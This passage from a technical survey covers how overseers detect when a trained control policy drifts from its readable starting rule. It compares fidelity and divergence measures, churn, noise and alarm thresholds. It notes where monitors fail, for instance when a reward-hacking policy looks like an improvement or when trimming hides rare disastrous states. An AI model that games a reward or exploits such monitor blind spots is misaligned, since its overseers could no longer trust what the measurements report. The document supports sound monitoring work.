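Missing features can produce a low score for a simple policy. Suppose a checkpoint pushes right whenever $\theta + 0.5\omega$ is positive, and $\theta$ and $0.5\omega$ are independent and spread evenly over the same range, centered on zero. A two-leaf tree that can test only one raw input at a time matches this policy in at most 75% of states. Testing the other input on each side gives the tree four leaves and raises that to 87.5%. If the tree also has $\theta + 0.5\omega$ as an input, it can match the policy perfectly with two leaves. Al-Tamari and Kadour added a feature of this kind, which they call pole urgency, to keep their tree shallow.

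So the check is to add plausible features and refit a tree of the same size. If the score recovers, the policy is still simple and the overseer was describing it with the wrong features. Each new feature must itself be readable, since a tree that took the network's own output as an input would score 100% and explain nothing. A related test is to look for states that have identical tree inputs but in which the checkpoint acts differently, because no tree of any size can match both actions. Such states can occur when the network receives more information than the tree. In Bastani and colleagues' Pong experiment, for example, the network worked from screen images and the tree from seven numbers.

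If the method recovers known trees and new features don't help, the policy has probably become more complex. The overseer can test this by allowing more leaves. If the policy is more complex, the score should rise as the tree grows, perhaps from 81% with 4 leaves to 95% with 40. The overseer would then have lost the short explanation, but the extra leaves may describe situations that the policy has learned to handle well.

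## Measuring how far the policy is from its starting rule

A good refit shows that some short rule describes the policy, but that rule may be unrelated to the one training started from. To measure drift, an overseer has to compare each checkpoint with the frozen starting rule. This requires a formula for scoring the difference in a single state and a set of states to average over, and the choice of states can matter more than the choice of formula.

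The formulas apply to any pair of policies, but in most of the experiments below, researchers compared a network with a tree distilled from it, or a trained policy with a base policy, rather than a policy with the readable rule it started as.

### Counting matching actions

Rule agreement, which is how often the learned policy and its starting rule choose the same action, is the simplest measure. It needs only a list of states and the two policies, with no rewards or probabilities. *ReShap* (2026) uses the same measure to score distilled copies of policies and calls it the fidelity score. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) also scores distilled copies this way, using 20,000 held-out state-action pairs.

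Agreement can be high for a trivial reason when one action dominates. Suppose a delivery robot's rule brakes in 3% of states. A policy that never brakes agrees with the rule 97% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_c}{1 - p_c}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_c$ is the agreement expected if the two policies chose actions independently, each with its own overall action frequencies. For the policy that never brakes, both are 0.97, so kappa is 0.

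Kappa depends on how common each action is, as well as on how often the policy and the starting rule agree. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with two vets who judged whether dogs were fit for breeding. The vets agreed on 53 of 60 left eyes (88%), but 52 of those shared verdicts were "yes" and only one was "no", and kappa was 0.18. When Kowalska and colleagues rebalanced the data to 27 shared "yes" and 26 shared "no" verdicts, with the same seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77. Kappa can therefore change between two checkpoints just because an action has become rarer. If the starting rule picks the same action in every test state, kappa is 0 for any policy that varies its actions at all.

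It is safer to report agreement for each action as well. If both policies choose an action in $d$ states and only one of them chooses it in $e$ states, agreement on that action is $2d/(2d+e)$. For the vets' "no" verdicts, this is $2/(2+7)$, or 22%. An overseer who saw only the overall 88% would miss this, which would matter if "no" meant "brake".

The same problem arises with far more than two actions. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, distilled a network that controls a small simulated power grid into a tree with 100 leaves. The tree matched the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states, far more often than picking at random from the 219 possible actions would. But they report that a single leaf, which always chooses the most common action, covers 89.6% of the samples. If the test states divide the same way, matches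 on all other actions make up at most 10.4% of states, so always choosing the most common action would have matched the network at least 67.9% of the time. Kappa would then be no higher than about 0.45.

Like the acrobot trees in the previous section, this tree outperformed its teacher. It kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 test episodes, while the network did so in 37. A count of mismatches between the two can't show this difference in performance.

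### Weighting a disagreement by its cost

VIPER's weights, from the previous section, depend on the worst action available in each state. For measuring drift it makes more sense to use the action the checkpoint chose. Bastani and colleagues define that loss too, with the trained network as the reference. With the starting rule $\rho$ as the reference, it becomes

$$\ell(s) = V^{\rho}(s) - Q^{\rho}(s, \pi_k(s)).$$

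$V$ and $Q$ mean the same as in VIPER, with the rule in place of the teacher. If the rule would have collected 60 more points and the checkpoint's push reduces that to 20, the lost value is 40. If the push raises it to 70, the lost value is −10. The sign therefore shows whether the push did harm or improved the outcome, at least as the chosen reward defines them.

Bastani and colleagues prove that averaging this loss over the states the new policy visits, then multiplying by the number of steps, gives exactly the reference's return minus the new policy's. If the cart's one-line rule lasts 40 steps and a checkpoint lasts all 500, the average loss is $(40-500)/500 = -0.92$ per step.

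That exactness limits the average's use as a warning. Computed with the proxy reward, the average adds nothing to the two proxy returns, which the overseer already has, and a policy that hacks the reward will look like an improvement. Using the true reward is more promising. Because the rule is frozen, an overseer could carefully estimate $V^{\rho}$ and $Q^{\rho}$ under the true reward once, then use those estimates to score every later checkpoint. But the estimates would have to hold in states that the checkpoint reaches and the rule never did, where they are likely to be least accurate.

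Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared values more directly. They ran a network and its distilled copy from the same starting states and computed the root-mean-square difference between their returns, divided by the largest absolute return. On mountain car, with 400 starting states, they judged that plain action agreement predicted the copy's performance better than this value error did. This is only one small task, but it suggests that including rewards doesn't by itself make a measure more informative.

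### Comparing probabilities in one state

A policy can change substantially without changing its most likely action. Suppose that in one state the rule gives left a probability of 0.9 and right 0.1, while the checkpoint gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Left is the most likely action under both, so agreement in this state is 100%. But if both sample their actions from these probabilities, the checkpoint goes right four times as often as the rule.

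The formulas below all detect this change. *On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) collects and compares most of them. Throughout, $p_a$ is the checkpoint's probability for action $a$, $q_a$ is the rule's, and $m_a$ is the average of the two.

| Measure | Formula | Value here | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | $\frac{1}{2}\sum_a \lvert p_a - q_a \rvert$ | 0.30 | 0 to 1 |
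| KL divergence, policy to rule | $\sum_a p_a \ln (p_a/q_a)$ | 0.31 nats | 0 to infinity |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | $\frac{1}{2}\sum_a p_a \ln (p_a/m_a) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_a q_a \ln (q_a/m_a)$ | 0.063 nats | 0 to 0.69 |
| Hellinger distance | $\sqrt{\sum_a (\sqrt{p_a} - \sqrt{q_a})^2}$ | 0.36 | 0 to 1.41 |
| Chi-squared divergence | $\sum_a (p_a - q_a)^2/q_a$ | 1.0 | 0 to infinity |

**Total variation** is the easiest to interpret. If you paired the random draws of the two policies so that they matched as often as possible, they would still choose different actions 30% of the time. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) reports the same sum without the factor of one half, so its numbers are twice as large. Total variation doesn't measure how unusual the new behaviour is under the rule. Suppose the rule went right with probability 0.01 and the checkpoint does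 so with probability 0.31. Total variation is still 0.30, although the policy now goes right 31 times as often as the rule would. KL rises to 0.82 and chi-squared to 9.1.

**KL divergence** is the average, over the actions the checkpoint takes, of the log of how much likelier the checkpoint is than the rule to take them:

$$0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.9} + 0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.1} = -0.24 + 0.55 = 0.31.$$

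The unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural. The direction matters, since swapping the two policies gives 0.23. KL from policy to rule gets large when the policy does something the rule hardly ever did, while KL from rule to policy gets large when the policy has stopped doing something the rule used to do. If the rule brakes with probability 0.1 and the policy's probability falls to 0.0001, KL from policy to rule is only 0.10, while KL from rule to policy is 0.60. An overseer worried about lost safety behaviors needs KL from rule to policy. Papers differ in which direction they report. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026), for instance, measures from the old policy to the new one.

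A crisp rule causes a worse problem because it can make the divergence infinite. When the cart is right of centre, the one-line rule gives "right" a probability of zero. If the checkpoint gives it 0.01, the sum includes $0.01 \ln(0.01/0)$, which counts as infinite. One such state makes the average over all states infinite, whether the checkpoint goes right 1% of the time or 99%. Chi-squared has the same problem.

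The usual remedy is to soften the rule by mixing in a little randomness:

$$q'_a = (1-\varepsilon)\,q_a + \frac{\varepsilon}{\text{number of actions}}.$$

With two actions and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the rule's probabilities change from $(1, 0)$ to $(0.99, 0.01)$, and a checkpoint that goes right half the time scores 1.61 nats. With $\varepsilon = 0.0002$, the same checkpoint scores 3.91. So $\varepsilon$ has to stay the same for the whole training run, and a score is mainly useful for comparison with others that used the same $\varepsilon$. With a ProLoNet, the overseer could use the untrained network's probabilities as the reference, since they are rarely exactly zero, but the score would then measure distance from a blurred version of the rule.

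**Jensen-Shannon divergence** avoids the infinity by comparing each policy with the average of the two, here $(0.75, 0.25)$. Its value is the same in both directions. *JSON-Bag* (2025) averages its square root over a set of game states to get a distance between two game-playing agents. Its drawback is that the divergence can't exceed $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If a policy always takes an action that the rule almost never took, the score is close to 0.69 whether the rule gave that action a probability of one in a thousand or one in a billion.

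**Hellinger distance** compares the square roots of probabilities, which gives more weight to changes in small probabilities. A rise from 0 to 0.01 adds 0.01 to the sum under the root, while a rise from 0.50 to 0.51 adds only 0.00005. Total variation counts both changes equally. Hellinger is convenient when an action has several independent parts, such as steering and braking, because $1 - \frac{1}{2}H^2$ for the whole action is the product of its values for each part. Gibbs and Su warn that some authors rescale the distance to run from 0 to 1 and others report its square.

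**Chi-squared divergence** is the most sensitive to actions that were rare under the rule. In the worked state it is $0.09/0.9 + 0.09/0.1 = 1$, and the rarer action contributes nine-tenths of the total. This sensitivity makes averages unstable, because a few states can determine the score.

Total variation in a state cannot exceed $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, so a KL of 0.02 guarantees that total variation is at most 0.1. A large KL does not guarantee a large total variation, since it may come from one action with a tiny probability under the rule.

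Whether to compute these distances should depend on how the deployed policy chooses its actions. If it always takes the most probable action, the shift from $(0.9, 0.1)$ to $(0.6, 0.4)$ does not change its behavior, but a further shift that made the second action more probable would.

### When the action is a number

Neither exact agreement nor total variation is useful for a controller that outputs a force. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (2021) points out that the total variation between two policies that each output a single value is 1, the maximum, unless the values are identical. By either measure, a force of 2.99 is no closer to 3.00 than a force of −3.00 is.

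Scaled mean error works better:

$$E_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\lvert \pi_k(s_i) - \rho(s_i) \rvert}{u_{\max} - u_{\min}},$$

where $u_{\max}$ and $u_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest allowed outputs. If forces run from −3 to 3 and the checkpoint applies 2.8 where the rule applies 3.0, the error is $0.2/6$, or about 3%. The scaling lets an overseer average over a steering angle and a motor voltage without the one in larger units dominating. Al-Tamari and Kadour used the mean squared error instead, which penalises a few large differences more than many small ones, along with $R^2$, which typically sets the error against how much the reference's output varies.

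The absolute error doesn't show the direction of the difference. A checkpoint that always pushes 0.2 too far to the right has the same score as one that alternates between 0.2 too far right and 0.2 too far left, but only the steady bias is likely to carry the cart off the end of the track. Reporting the average signed difference as well would distinguish the two.

If the policy outputs a distribution over forces, the overseer can use the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For two fixed forces, it is the gap between them.

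### Whose states to average over

All of these formulas score one state at a time. The overseer can average the scores over states from the rule's runs, states from the checkpoint's runs, or a fixed test set, and this choice can change which checkpoint appears to have drifted further.

Suppose the starting rule recovers well when the pole leans steeply, which happens in 1% of its steps. Checkpoint A chooses a different action from the rule in 5% of ordinary states and in no steep ones. Checkpoint B does so in 1% of ordinary states and 80% of steep ones. Because B recovers badly, the pole leans steeply in 20% of B's steps, but still in only 1% of A's.

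| States used | Disagreement, A | Disagreement, B |
|---|---|---|
| The rule's runs | 5.0% | 1.8% |
| The checkpoint's own runs | 5.0% | 16.8% |
| Fixed test set, half of it steep leans | 2.5% | 40.5% |

B looks like the more faithful checkpoint on the rule's states, but it looks far worse on either of the other sets. Only B has lost the ability to recover.

The overseer has to collect states from the rule's runs only once, but they can't include any situation that only the new policy gets into. The checkpoint's own runs include those situations, but the score can then change just because the policy visits different states, as with refit fidelity.

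A fixed test set keeps the comparison stable and can include dangerous states that neither policy reaches often. An overseer can build one from past incidents and from simulator runs that start with the pole already leaning. Steep leans are more common in such a set than in normal operation, so the average disagreement across the set doesn't show how often the policies disagree in practice. It is better to report each group of states separately. Dmitruka and Freivalds similarly collected only states in which at least one power line carried more than 85% of its limit, so their 78.3% figure describes a grid under stress and may not apply to a lightly loaded one.

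An evenly spaced grid can be a biased sample of the states a policy encounters. Dahlin and colleagues tested cart-pole policies on a grid with ten values for each of the four inputs. They caution that many of those states may rarely occur in real episodes, which could explain why agreement on the grid tracked performance poorly for some of their trees. The grid also left out states that do occur, because it covered cart velocities only from −0.05 to 0.05, and a single push in the standard simulator changes the velocity by about 0.2.

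*Fibration Policy Optimization* also defines the maximum over states, which reveals rare failures that an average would hide. However, a single odd state that may not matter can determine the maximum. A high percentile, such as the score that 99% of states fall below, is a reasonable compromise.

### Small differences that add up

Even with well-chosen states, comparing actions one step at a time can badly understate how differently two policies turn out. Suppose a robot works near a staircase, and falling down it is irreversible. Under the starting rule the robot falls with probability 0.001 per step, and under the checkpoint with probability 0.01. The difference per step is 0.009, which would look negligible on any chart of total variation. Over 200 steps, the shares of episodes that end at the bottom of the stairs are

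$$1 - 0.999^{200} \approx 18\% \quad\text{and}\quad 1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 87\%.$$

Averaging over the checkpoint's own runs makes it look closer to the rule than averaging over the rule's runs does. We assume the two policies agree once the robot has fallen, because neither can do anything useful from then on. The checkpoint's robot spends more of its time at the bottom of the stairs, so the average total variation is only 0.004 on its runs, against 0.008 on the rule's runs.

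The *occupancy measure* records where a policy ends up, as well as what it does there. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define it as

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\big(P_0 + \gamma P_1 + \gamma^2 P_2 + \cdots\big),$$

where $P_t$ is the probability that the policy is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later visits count for less, and $(1-\gamma)$ scales the total so that all the pairs sum to 1. A version for states alone leaves out the action. In episodes of fixed length without discounting, the equivalent is simply the share of steps the policy spends in each state.

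For the staircase, the rule's robot spends about 9% of its 200 steps at the bottom and the checkpoint's robot about 57%. The total variation between these two occupancy measures is 0.47, more than fifty times the difference per step. Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar irreversible state to prove that penalising action differences can't guarantee a policy at least as good as the base policy. (If each episode consists of a single action, the two kinds of distance are the same, because there are no later states to reach.)

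### Estimating the distance with a classifier

An overseer can count visits to each state when there are only two, but counting fails with continuous states because a policy almost never visits exactly the same state twice. Laidlaw and colleagues follow earlier work and train a classifier to distinguish the states visited by the two policies.

The overseer records equal numbers of states from the rule's runs and the checkpoint's runs, and trains a network $d(s)$ to minimise

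$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_k}\big[\ln(1 + e^{-d(s)})\big] + \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho}\big[\ln(1 + e^{d(s)})\big].$$

This rewards high values of $d$ on the checkpoint's states and low values on the rule's. Suppose the checkpoint visits some region six times as often as the rule. Six of every seven recorded states there come from the checkpoint, so the best possible classifier gives odds of six to one. Those odds are the ratio of the two occupancy measures, and $d(s)$ is their logarithm:

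$$d(s) = \ln \frac{\mu_{\pi_k}(s)}{\mu_\rho(s)}.$$

The average of $d(s)$ over the checkpoint's states is then the KL divergence between the occupancy measures, and the average of $e^{d(s)} - 1$ is the chi-squared divergence. A perfect classifier for the staircase would give $d = 1.80$ at the bottom and $-0.74$ elsewhere. The KL divergence is $0.57 \times 1.80 + 0.43 \times (-0.74)$, or about 0.70 nats, compared with 0.014 nats for a single step at the top of the stairs. The chi-squared divergence is about 2.7. Adding the action as an input to the classifier gives the distance between state-action occupancy measures.

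In a simulator of insulin dosing, Laidlaw and colleagues compared the classifier's output with the exact log ratio and found a close match. Exponentiating $d$ can produce enormous numbers, so to keep training stable they had to clip the classifier's contribution to the reward and trim the top and bottom 1% of values when estimating chi-squared. These fixes make sense for training, but trimming is risky in a monitor. If the checkpoint spends 0.5% of its steps in a disastrous state that the rule never entered, trimming may remove exactly those steps. An overseer should look at the highest-scoring states before discarding them.

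A flexible classifier can memorise its training states and appear to distinguish two identical policies, so the overseer should score it on episodes it wasn't trained on. The overseer also needs a baseline score for when nothing has changed, which comes from training the same classifier to distinguish two separate batches of the rule's own runs. If the policies share almost no states, the classifier separates them perfectly and its output is a poor measure of how far apart they are.

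A large occupancy distance isn't evidence of harm either. The one-line cart rule soon drops the pole, so a checkpoint that balances properly will be far from it by this measure. The measure is more informative when the starting rule already works and usually keeps the system in states the owner finds acceptable.

### Matching the measure to the policy

| Measure | Kind of policy it suits | Data it needs |
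|---|---|---|
| Rule agreement | Discrete actions, always takes its preferred one | Test states and both policies' actions |
| Kappa and agreement per action | Discrete actions, with one or two very common | The same, with enough examples of each rare action |
| Lost value | Any policy whose starting rule has a trustworthy value estimate | States from the checkpoint's runs, plus the rule's $V$ and $Q$ |
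| Total variation | Discrete actions drawn at random | Test states and both sets of probabilities |
| KL divergence | Random actions, where new or abandoned actions matter | The same, with a softened rule if it is crisp |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | Random actions and a crisp starting rule | Test states and both sets of probabilities |
| Hellinger distance | Random actions with several independent parts | The same, for each part of the action |
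| Chi-squared divergence | Random actions, where rare ones could be dangerous | The same as KL, with many more states for a stable average |
| Scaled mean error | Continuous actions with one output per state | Test states, both outputs and the allowed range |
| Occupancy distance | Any policy whose actions affect later states, especially irreversibly | Whole episodes from both policies and a trained classifier |

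## Telling meaningful change from ordinary training noise

Suppose the best four-leaf tree matches 92% of one checkpoint's actions and 87% of the next one's. Refitting the tree repeatedly shows how much of that drop could come from the fitting. But the policy also changes from one update to the next even when nothing important has happened, and these ordinary changes can be surprisingly large. The fidelity curve alone doesn't distinguish them from drift.

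### How much one update changes

Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured this movement in programs learning Atari games. Most of their experiments used the DQN family of algorithms, in which a neural network estimates the value of each action and the preferred action is the one with the highest estimate. These algorithms keep an older copy of the network to stabilise training. Schaul and colleagues counted how often the preferred action differed between the current network and this copy when the copy was exactly one update behind, using states from the program's stored experience.

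In a typical DQN run on Atari, the preferred action changed in about 10% of states after a single update. Schaul and colleagues call this *policy churn* because much of the change may be unnecessary for learning. When they asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates a 10% change would take, the median guess was 1,000.

Across 15 Atari games, the rate averaged about 9% for DoubleDQN, a refinement of DQN, and 6% for R2D2, a larger agent with a memory. In a set of 3D environments, R2D2's rate was about 20%. In Pong, the rate was still about 5% late in training, when the score had stopped improving. In preliminary tests, an actor-critic algorithm, which trains a policy network directly, had comparable churn that fell to zero as the learning rate did.

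Churn doesn't always keep accumulating. For R2D2, the share of states where two versions of the policy differed rose quickly with the number of updates between them, then levelled off, generally between 20% and 60%. A version 100 updates later usually differed little more than one 20 updates later. An overseer can look for drift by plotting this share against the number of updates between versions. Churn alone should produce a quick rise and then a plateau, while drift should keep raising the curve. However, churn doesn't always produce a clear plateau, and DoubleDQN's difference grew more steadily in the game Gravitar.

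Much of the late churn is probably harmless. In Catch, a small game in which a paddle catches a falling ball, most late changes came while the ball was still high and the exact move mattered little. In states with a clearly best action, the policy changed less and less. But low churn can also accompany failure. In the game Freeway, two of three runs collapsed to a score of zero, with much lower churn than the successful run.

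Suppose churn from one update changes the policy's preferred action in 100 of 1,000 test states. If 60 of those changes are away from the rule's action and 40 are back to it, agreement with the rule falls by two percentage points. If all 100 are away from it, agreement falls by ten. Agreement can therefore stay steady while the preferred action changes in many states, and a sudden drop may reverse at the next update.

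### Why an update affects other states

Schaul and colleagues tested several explanations for churn by continuing training from a good policy. Churn stayed high when they fixed either the data or the targets the network was learning to predict. It dropped sharply when they froze everything except the last layer, which left only a linear function to train. They concluded that churn probably needs both noisy updates and a network in which an update for one state can change the output for every other state.

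Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, worked out the second part. They define churn as the change in a network's output for inputs that were not in the training batch. If the network trains on action $a$ in state $s$, its value estimate for another pair $(\bar s, \bar a)$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta Q(\bar s, \bar a) \approx \alpha \; \nabla_\theta Q(\bar s,\bar a)^{\top}\, \nabla_\theta Q(s,a)\; \delta(s,a).$$

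Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\delta$ is the prediction error the update corrects. The gradient product measures how much the two estimates depend on the same parameters. With $\alpha = 0.01$, an error of 2 and a gradient product of 40, the other estimate rises by 0.8. If the network had valued "left" at 10.0 and "right" at 9.5 in that other state, and the update raises "right" by 0.8 and "left" by 0.1, the preferred action there changes from "left" to "right", even if the program hasn't visited that state for thousands of steps.

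The changes can also feed on each other. Changed value estimates alter which actions the policy prefers, the changed actions alter the targets for the next value update, and so on. Tang and Berseth call this the chain effect. Their remedy, CHAIN, adds a penalty for changing outputs on a second batch of states:

$$\text{loss} = L + \frac{\lambda}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} d_j^2 .$$

$L$ is the ordinary training loss, $M$ is the number of state-action pairs in the second batch, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For each pair, $d_j$ is the change in the network's value estimate since the previous update. For policy networks, a similar term penalises changes in the actions. The penalty reduced churn in every type of algorithm tested and usually improved the return. PPO, the algorithm behind many of the distilled networks described earlier, also churned, and more so as the networks got larger.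 With a network four times the usual width, PPO averaged 3,014 points on a simulated four-legged walker without the penalty and 4,917 with it.

CHAIN could make a fidelity curve easier to read, but it doesn't keep the policy near its starting rule. It compares each version with the one just before, so the policy can still move far from the rule in small steps. Suppressing churn also carries some risk, because Schaul and colleagues found that churn helps a program explore. When they had the program act with the older copy of its network, which removes most of the churn from its behaviour, performance fell in some games.

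More recent measurements suggest that the normal level of churn changes during training. Park (2026), in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling*, tracked the share of 2,048 recently visited states in which the preferred action changed between successive rounds of updates. Across ten Atari games, the share started high and fell as the policies settled. Each round includes many individual updates, so Park's figures aren't directly comparable with the 10%. Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, found that when networks had to keep adapting to new tasks, churn rose as they lost their ability to learn.

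These networks did not begin as readable rules. A policy compiled from a small decision tree might churn less than they do, because shifting one threshold slightly changes the action only in states near that threshold. An overseer would have to measure the policy's churn to find out.

### Estimating the noise

Ordinary policy updates, differences between tree fits, and the choice of test states can each shift a fidelity score even when the policy has not changed in any lasting way. The table gives a way to estimate each effect, with invented standard deviations in percentage points.

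| Source of noise | How to estimate it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Policy updates | Save ten versions of the policy close together, score them all on the same states, and average several refits for each | 3.0 |
| Tree refits | Fit one checkpoint repeatedly with different seeds and training samples, and score the trees on the same states | 1.5 |
| Sampled states | Keep the checkpoint and tree fixed, and resample the test episodes | 1.0 |

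Rule agreement has no refit noise because the starting rule is frozen. Refit fidelity has all three kinds.

The bootstrap is the usual tool for the last row. If the test set has 40 episodes, the overseer draws 40 of them at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. After a thousand such draws, the middle 95% of the scores gives an approximate interval. Drawing whole episodes rather than single states is important because states from the same episode may not be independent. With 1,000 independent states and a score of 90%, the standard error would be about one point. But if those states came from 20 episodes, and the tree matched either all or none of the states in each episode, there would be only 20 independent observations and the standard error would be nearly seven points. Real data will fall between these two cases.

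If the three sources are independent, their variances add, so the total standard deviation in the example is $\sqrt{3.0^2 + 1.5^2 + 1.0^2} = 3.5$ points. If the errors at two checkpoints are also independent, the difference between the checkpoints has a standard deviation of about $3.5\sqrt{2}$, or 4.9 points. Noise alone would therefore often produce a drop like the one from 92% to 87%.

Averaging nine refits instead of using one cuts the refit noise from 1.5 to 0.5, but the total noise only falls from 3.5 to 3.2. Averaging the score over several nearby versions of the policy would reduce the total much more. When two checkpoints share a test set, the overseer should bootstrap the difference between their scores directly, because an unusually hard set of episodes tends to lower both.

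### How much the old rule still explains

When a change is clearly larger than the noise, the policy may have kept its starting rule and learned some exceptions, or it may have replaced the rule with something else. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) addressed a similar problem in image classifiers by developing a measure of how much of a neural network's success a simpler classifier could explain.

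Their measure uses mutual information. Let $Y$ be the correct label, $F$ the network's prediction and $L$ the simple classifier's prediction. $I(F;Y)$ is how much the network's prediction reduces uncertainty about the correct label. $I(F;Y \mid L)$ is how much it still reduces that uncertainty for someone who already knows the simple classifier's prediction. The difference is the part of the network's success that the simple classifier can account for:

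$$\mu_Y(F;L) = I(F;Y) - I(F;Y \mid L).$$

Suppose 100 images are split evenly between two classes, with errors spread evenly across the classes. The simple classifier gets 80 right and the network gets 90 right, so $I(F;Y)$ is 0.53 bits. If the network gets those same 80 right and corrects 10 of the simple classifier's 20 mistakes, $\mu$ is 0.26 bits. If it instead gets 72 of the 80 right and corrects 18 of the 20 mistakes, it still gets 90 right, but $\mu$ falls to 0.17 bits. Both networks are equally accurate, but the first looks much more like the simple classifier with corrections added.

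Nakkiran and colleagues applied the measure to four two-class problems, three with images and one with synthetic data, using a linear classifier as the simple model. Early in training, the linear classifier accounted for most of the network's success. By the time the network matched the linear classifier's performance, $\mu$ was between 74% and 80% of $I(F;Y)$. A fake classifier that was equally informative about the labels but made its mistakes at random accounted for only 2% to 52%, so equal accuracy alone doesn't explain the linear classifier's higher share.

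After that point the networks kept improving, but $\mu$ levelled off near $I(L;Y)$, the linear classifier's information about the labels. It stayed there even when training continued until the network fitted every training example. The network had retained the linear classifier's information and added to it. An 18-layer network showed a similar pattern when smaller neural networks replaced the linear classifier.

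Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, found a related order of learning, in which networks use simple statistics first. They trained one image network on real pictures and another on synthetic ones that preserved only each class's averages and covariances. For about the first 50 steps, both were equally accurate on real pictures. Networks already trained on another image collection showed the same tendency, so it doesn't depend entirely on starting from random weights.

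The formula is easier to apply to a policy than the finding is. $F$ becomes the checkpoint's action and $L$ the starting rule's action, but $Y$ needs a replacement because nobody has labelled the correct action in each state. A slow but trusted planner could supply labels for a few thousand test states. As with lost value, those labels should reflect the true reward, not the proxy. The equivalent of the fake classifier is a made-up rule that picks the planner's action as often as the starting rule does but makes its mistakes in random states.

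There is less reason to expect a policy to retain its rule, because its data and targets change as it learns, while the classifiers learned from a fixed set of labelled examples. Supervised training also seems to involve far less churn. When Schaul and colleagues trained a classifier on handwritten digits, the average image changed label only about ten times during training. If each update changes the preferred action in 10% of states, DQN's ten million updates would change it about a million times in an average state.

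The closest result to starting from a rule is a theorem by Nakkiran and colleagues. In a simplified linear problem, a classifier that starts near a good simple solution can fit all its training data, including the noise, and still generalise as well as that solution. But when they started a small network from a deliberately bad solution, fitted partly to random labels, further training didn't improve its accuracy on new data. How well a model generalises after training therefore seems to depend on how good its starting point was, and people usually retrain a rule because it wasn't good enough.

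### Exceptions or a replacement

Without trusted labels, an overseer can still test whether the old rule survives as part of the new policy. It can fit two descriptions of equal length to each checkpoint: a fresh tree, and the starting rule with a few exceptions added. In the cart example, the amended rule might be "if the pole leans more than three degrees, push toward the lean; otherwise, follow the old rule". If the amended rule matches 97% of actions and the fresh tree matches 96%, the old rule is still a useful part of the explanation. If the scores are 70% and 96%, the policy has probably replaced the old rule.

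Lasting exceptions should also appear in the same states at each checkpoint. Suppose two successive checkpoints each disagree with the rule in 100 of 1,000 test states. If the disagreements fell at random, the checkpoints would share about ten of those states. An overlap of 90 would suggest that the policy has learned a stable exception, while one close to ten would look like churn. Values in between are harder to interpret, because churn can repeatedly affect the same states when two actions there are almost equally good.

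A person who understands the old rule has less to check when a policy adds exceptions to it than when the policy replaces it, because after a replacement someone has to review the whole policy again. Adding exceptions can still be unsafe, since one exception can cause serious damage.

### Setting an alarm in advance

Whoever sets an alarm has to choose its measure, test states, tree size, number of refits and threshold before training starts. Otherwise, someone looking at a finished run can nearly always find a combination that would have caught the failure. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (Liu, 2026) shows how much a choice made after training can matter. On cart pole, a policy assembled from eight networks' extracted rules beat one of those networks by 42 points but was 294 points below the best of them. Liu labels the first comparison exploratory because that network was chosen after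 training, based on its training return.

The threshold should come from runs known to be benign because people have checked their results against the true reward. Some of these runs need to have improved on the rule. If they all stayed close to it, the alarm would go off whenever the policy learned something. Normal churn changes during training, so each reading needs to be compared with readings from benign runs at the same stage. Changing the algorithm, network size or learning rate requires a new calibration.

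One benign run isn't enough to measure ordinary training noise, because healthy runs of the same algorithm can differ widely. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues, 2026) reports policies trained for 18 simulated control tasks with ten random seeds each. The standard algorithms earned high returns, but the policies from different seeds behaved very differently. In a running task, one began with a small hop, another walked, and a third hopped and then jumped. Liu found that independently trained networks agreed on only 51.4% of fresh states, no better than chance, although the sets of rules extracted from them overlapped substantially. Those networks started from random weights, and runs that begin from the same rule may differ less.

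*Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists tolerance intervals among the rigorous ways to measure performance variation. A tolerance interval is a range that should contain a stated share of future runs, with a stated level of confidence. A simple one-sided version takes the lowest score among $n$ benign runs as its lower bound. The confidence that at least a share $p$ of future benign runs will stay above that score is $1 - p^n$. With ten runs and $p = 0.9$, the confidence is only 65%. Reaching 95% takes 29 runs, which is practical for cart pole but may not be for a large system.

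Requiring a low score to persist for several checkpoints, say three in a row, filters out many brief dips. If each checkpoint had an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, the chance of three in a row would be 0.1%. Readings from the same run are correlated, so the actual improvement will be smaller. Waiting for several low scores also delays true alarms, which is a problem if behaviour shifts suddenly, as it has in some control tasks.

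Checking repeatedly also makes a false alarm more likely. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, a benign run with 100 checkpoints has a 63% chance of at least one. The standard Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable risk for the whole run by the number of checks. To keep the total risk below 5% over 100 checks, each check could have a false-alarm rate of only 0.05%, or one in 2,000. A handful of benign runs is too little data to estimate the alarm threshold that gives such a low rate.

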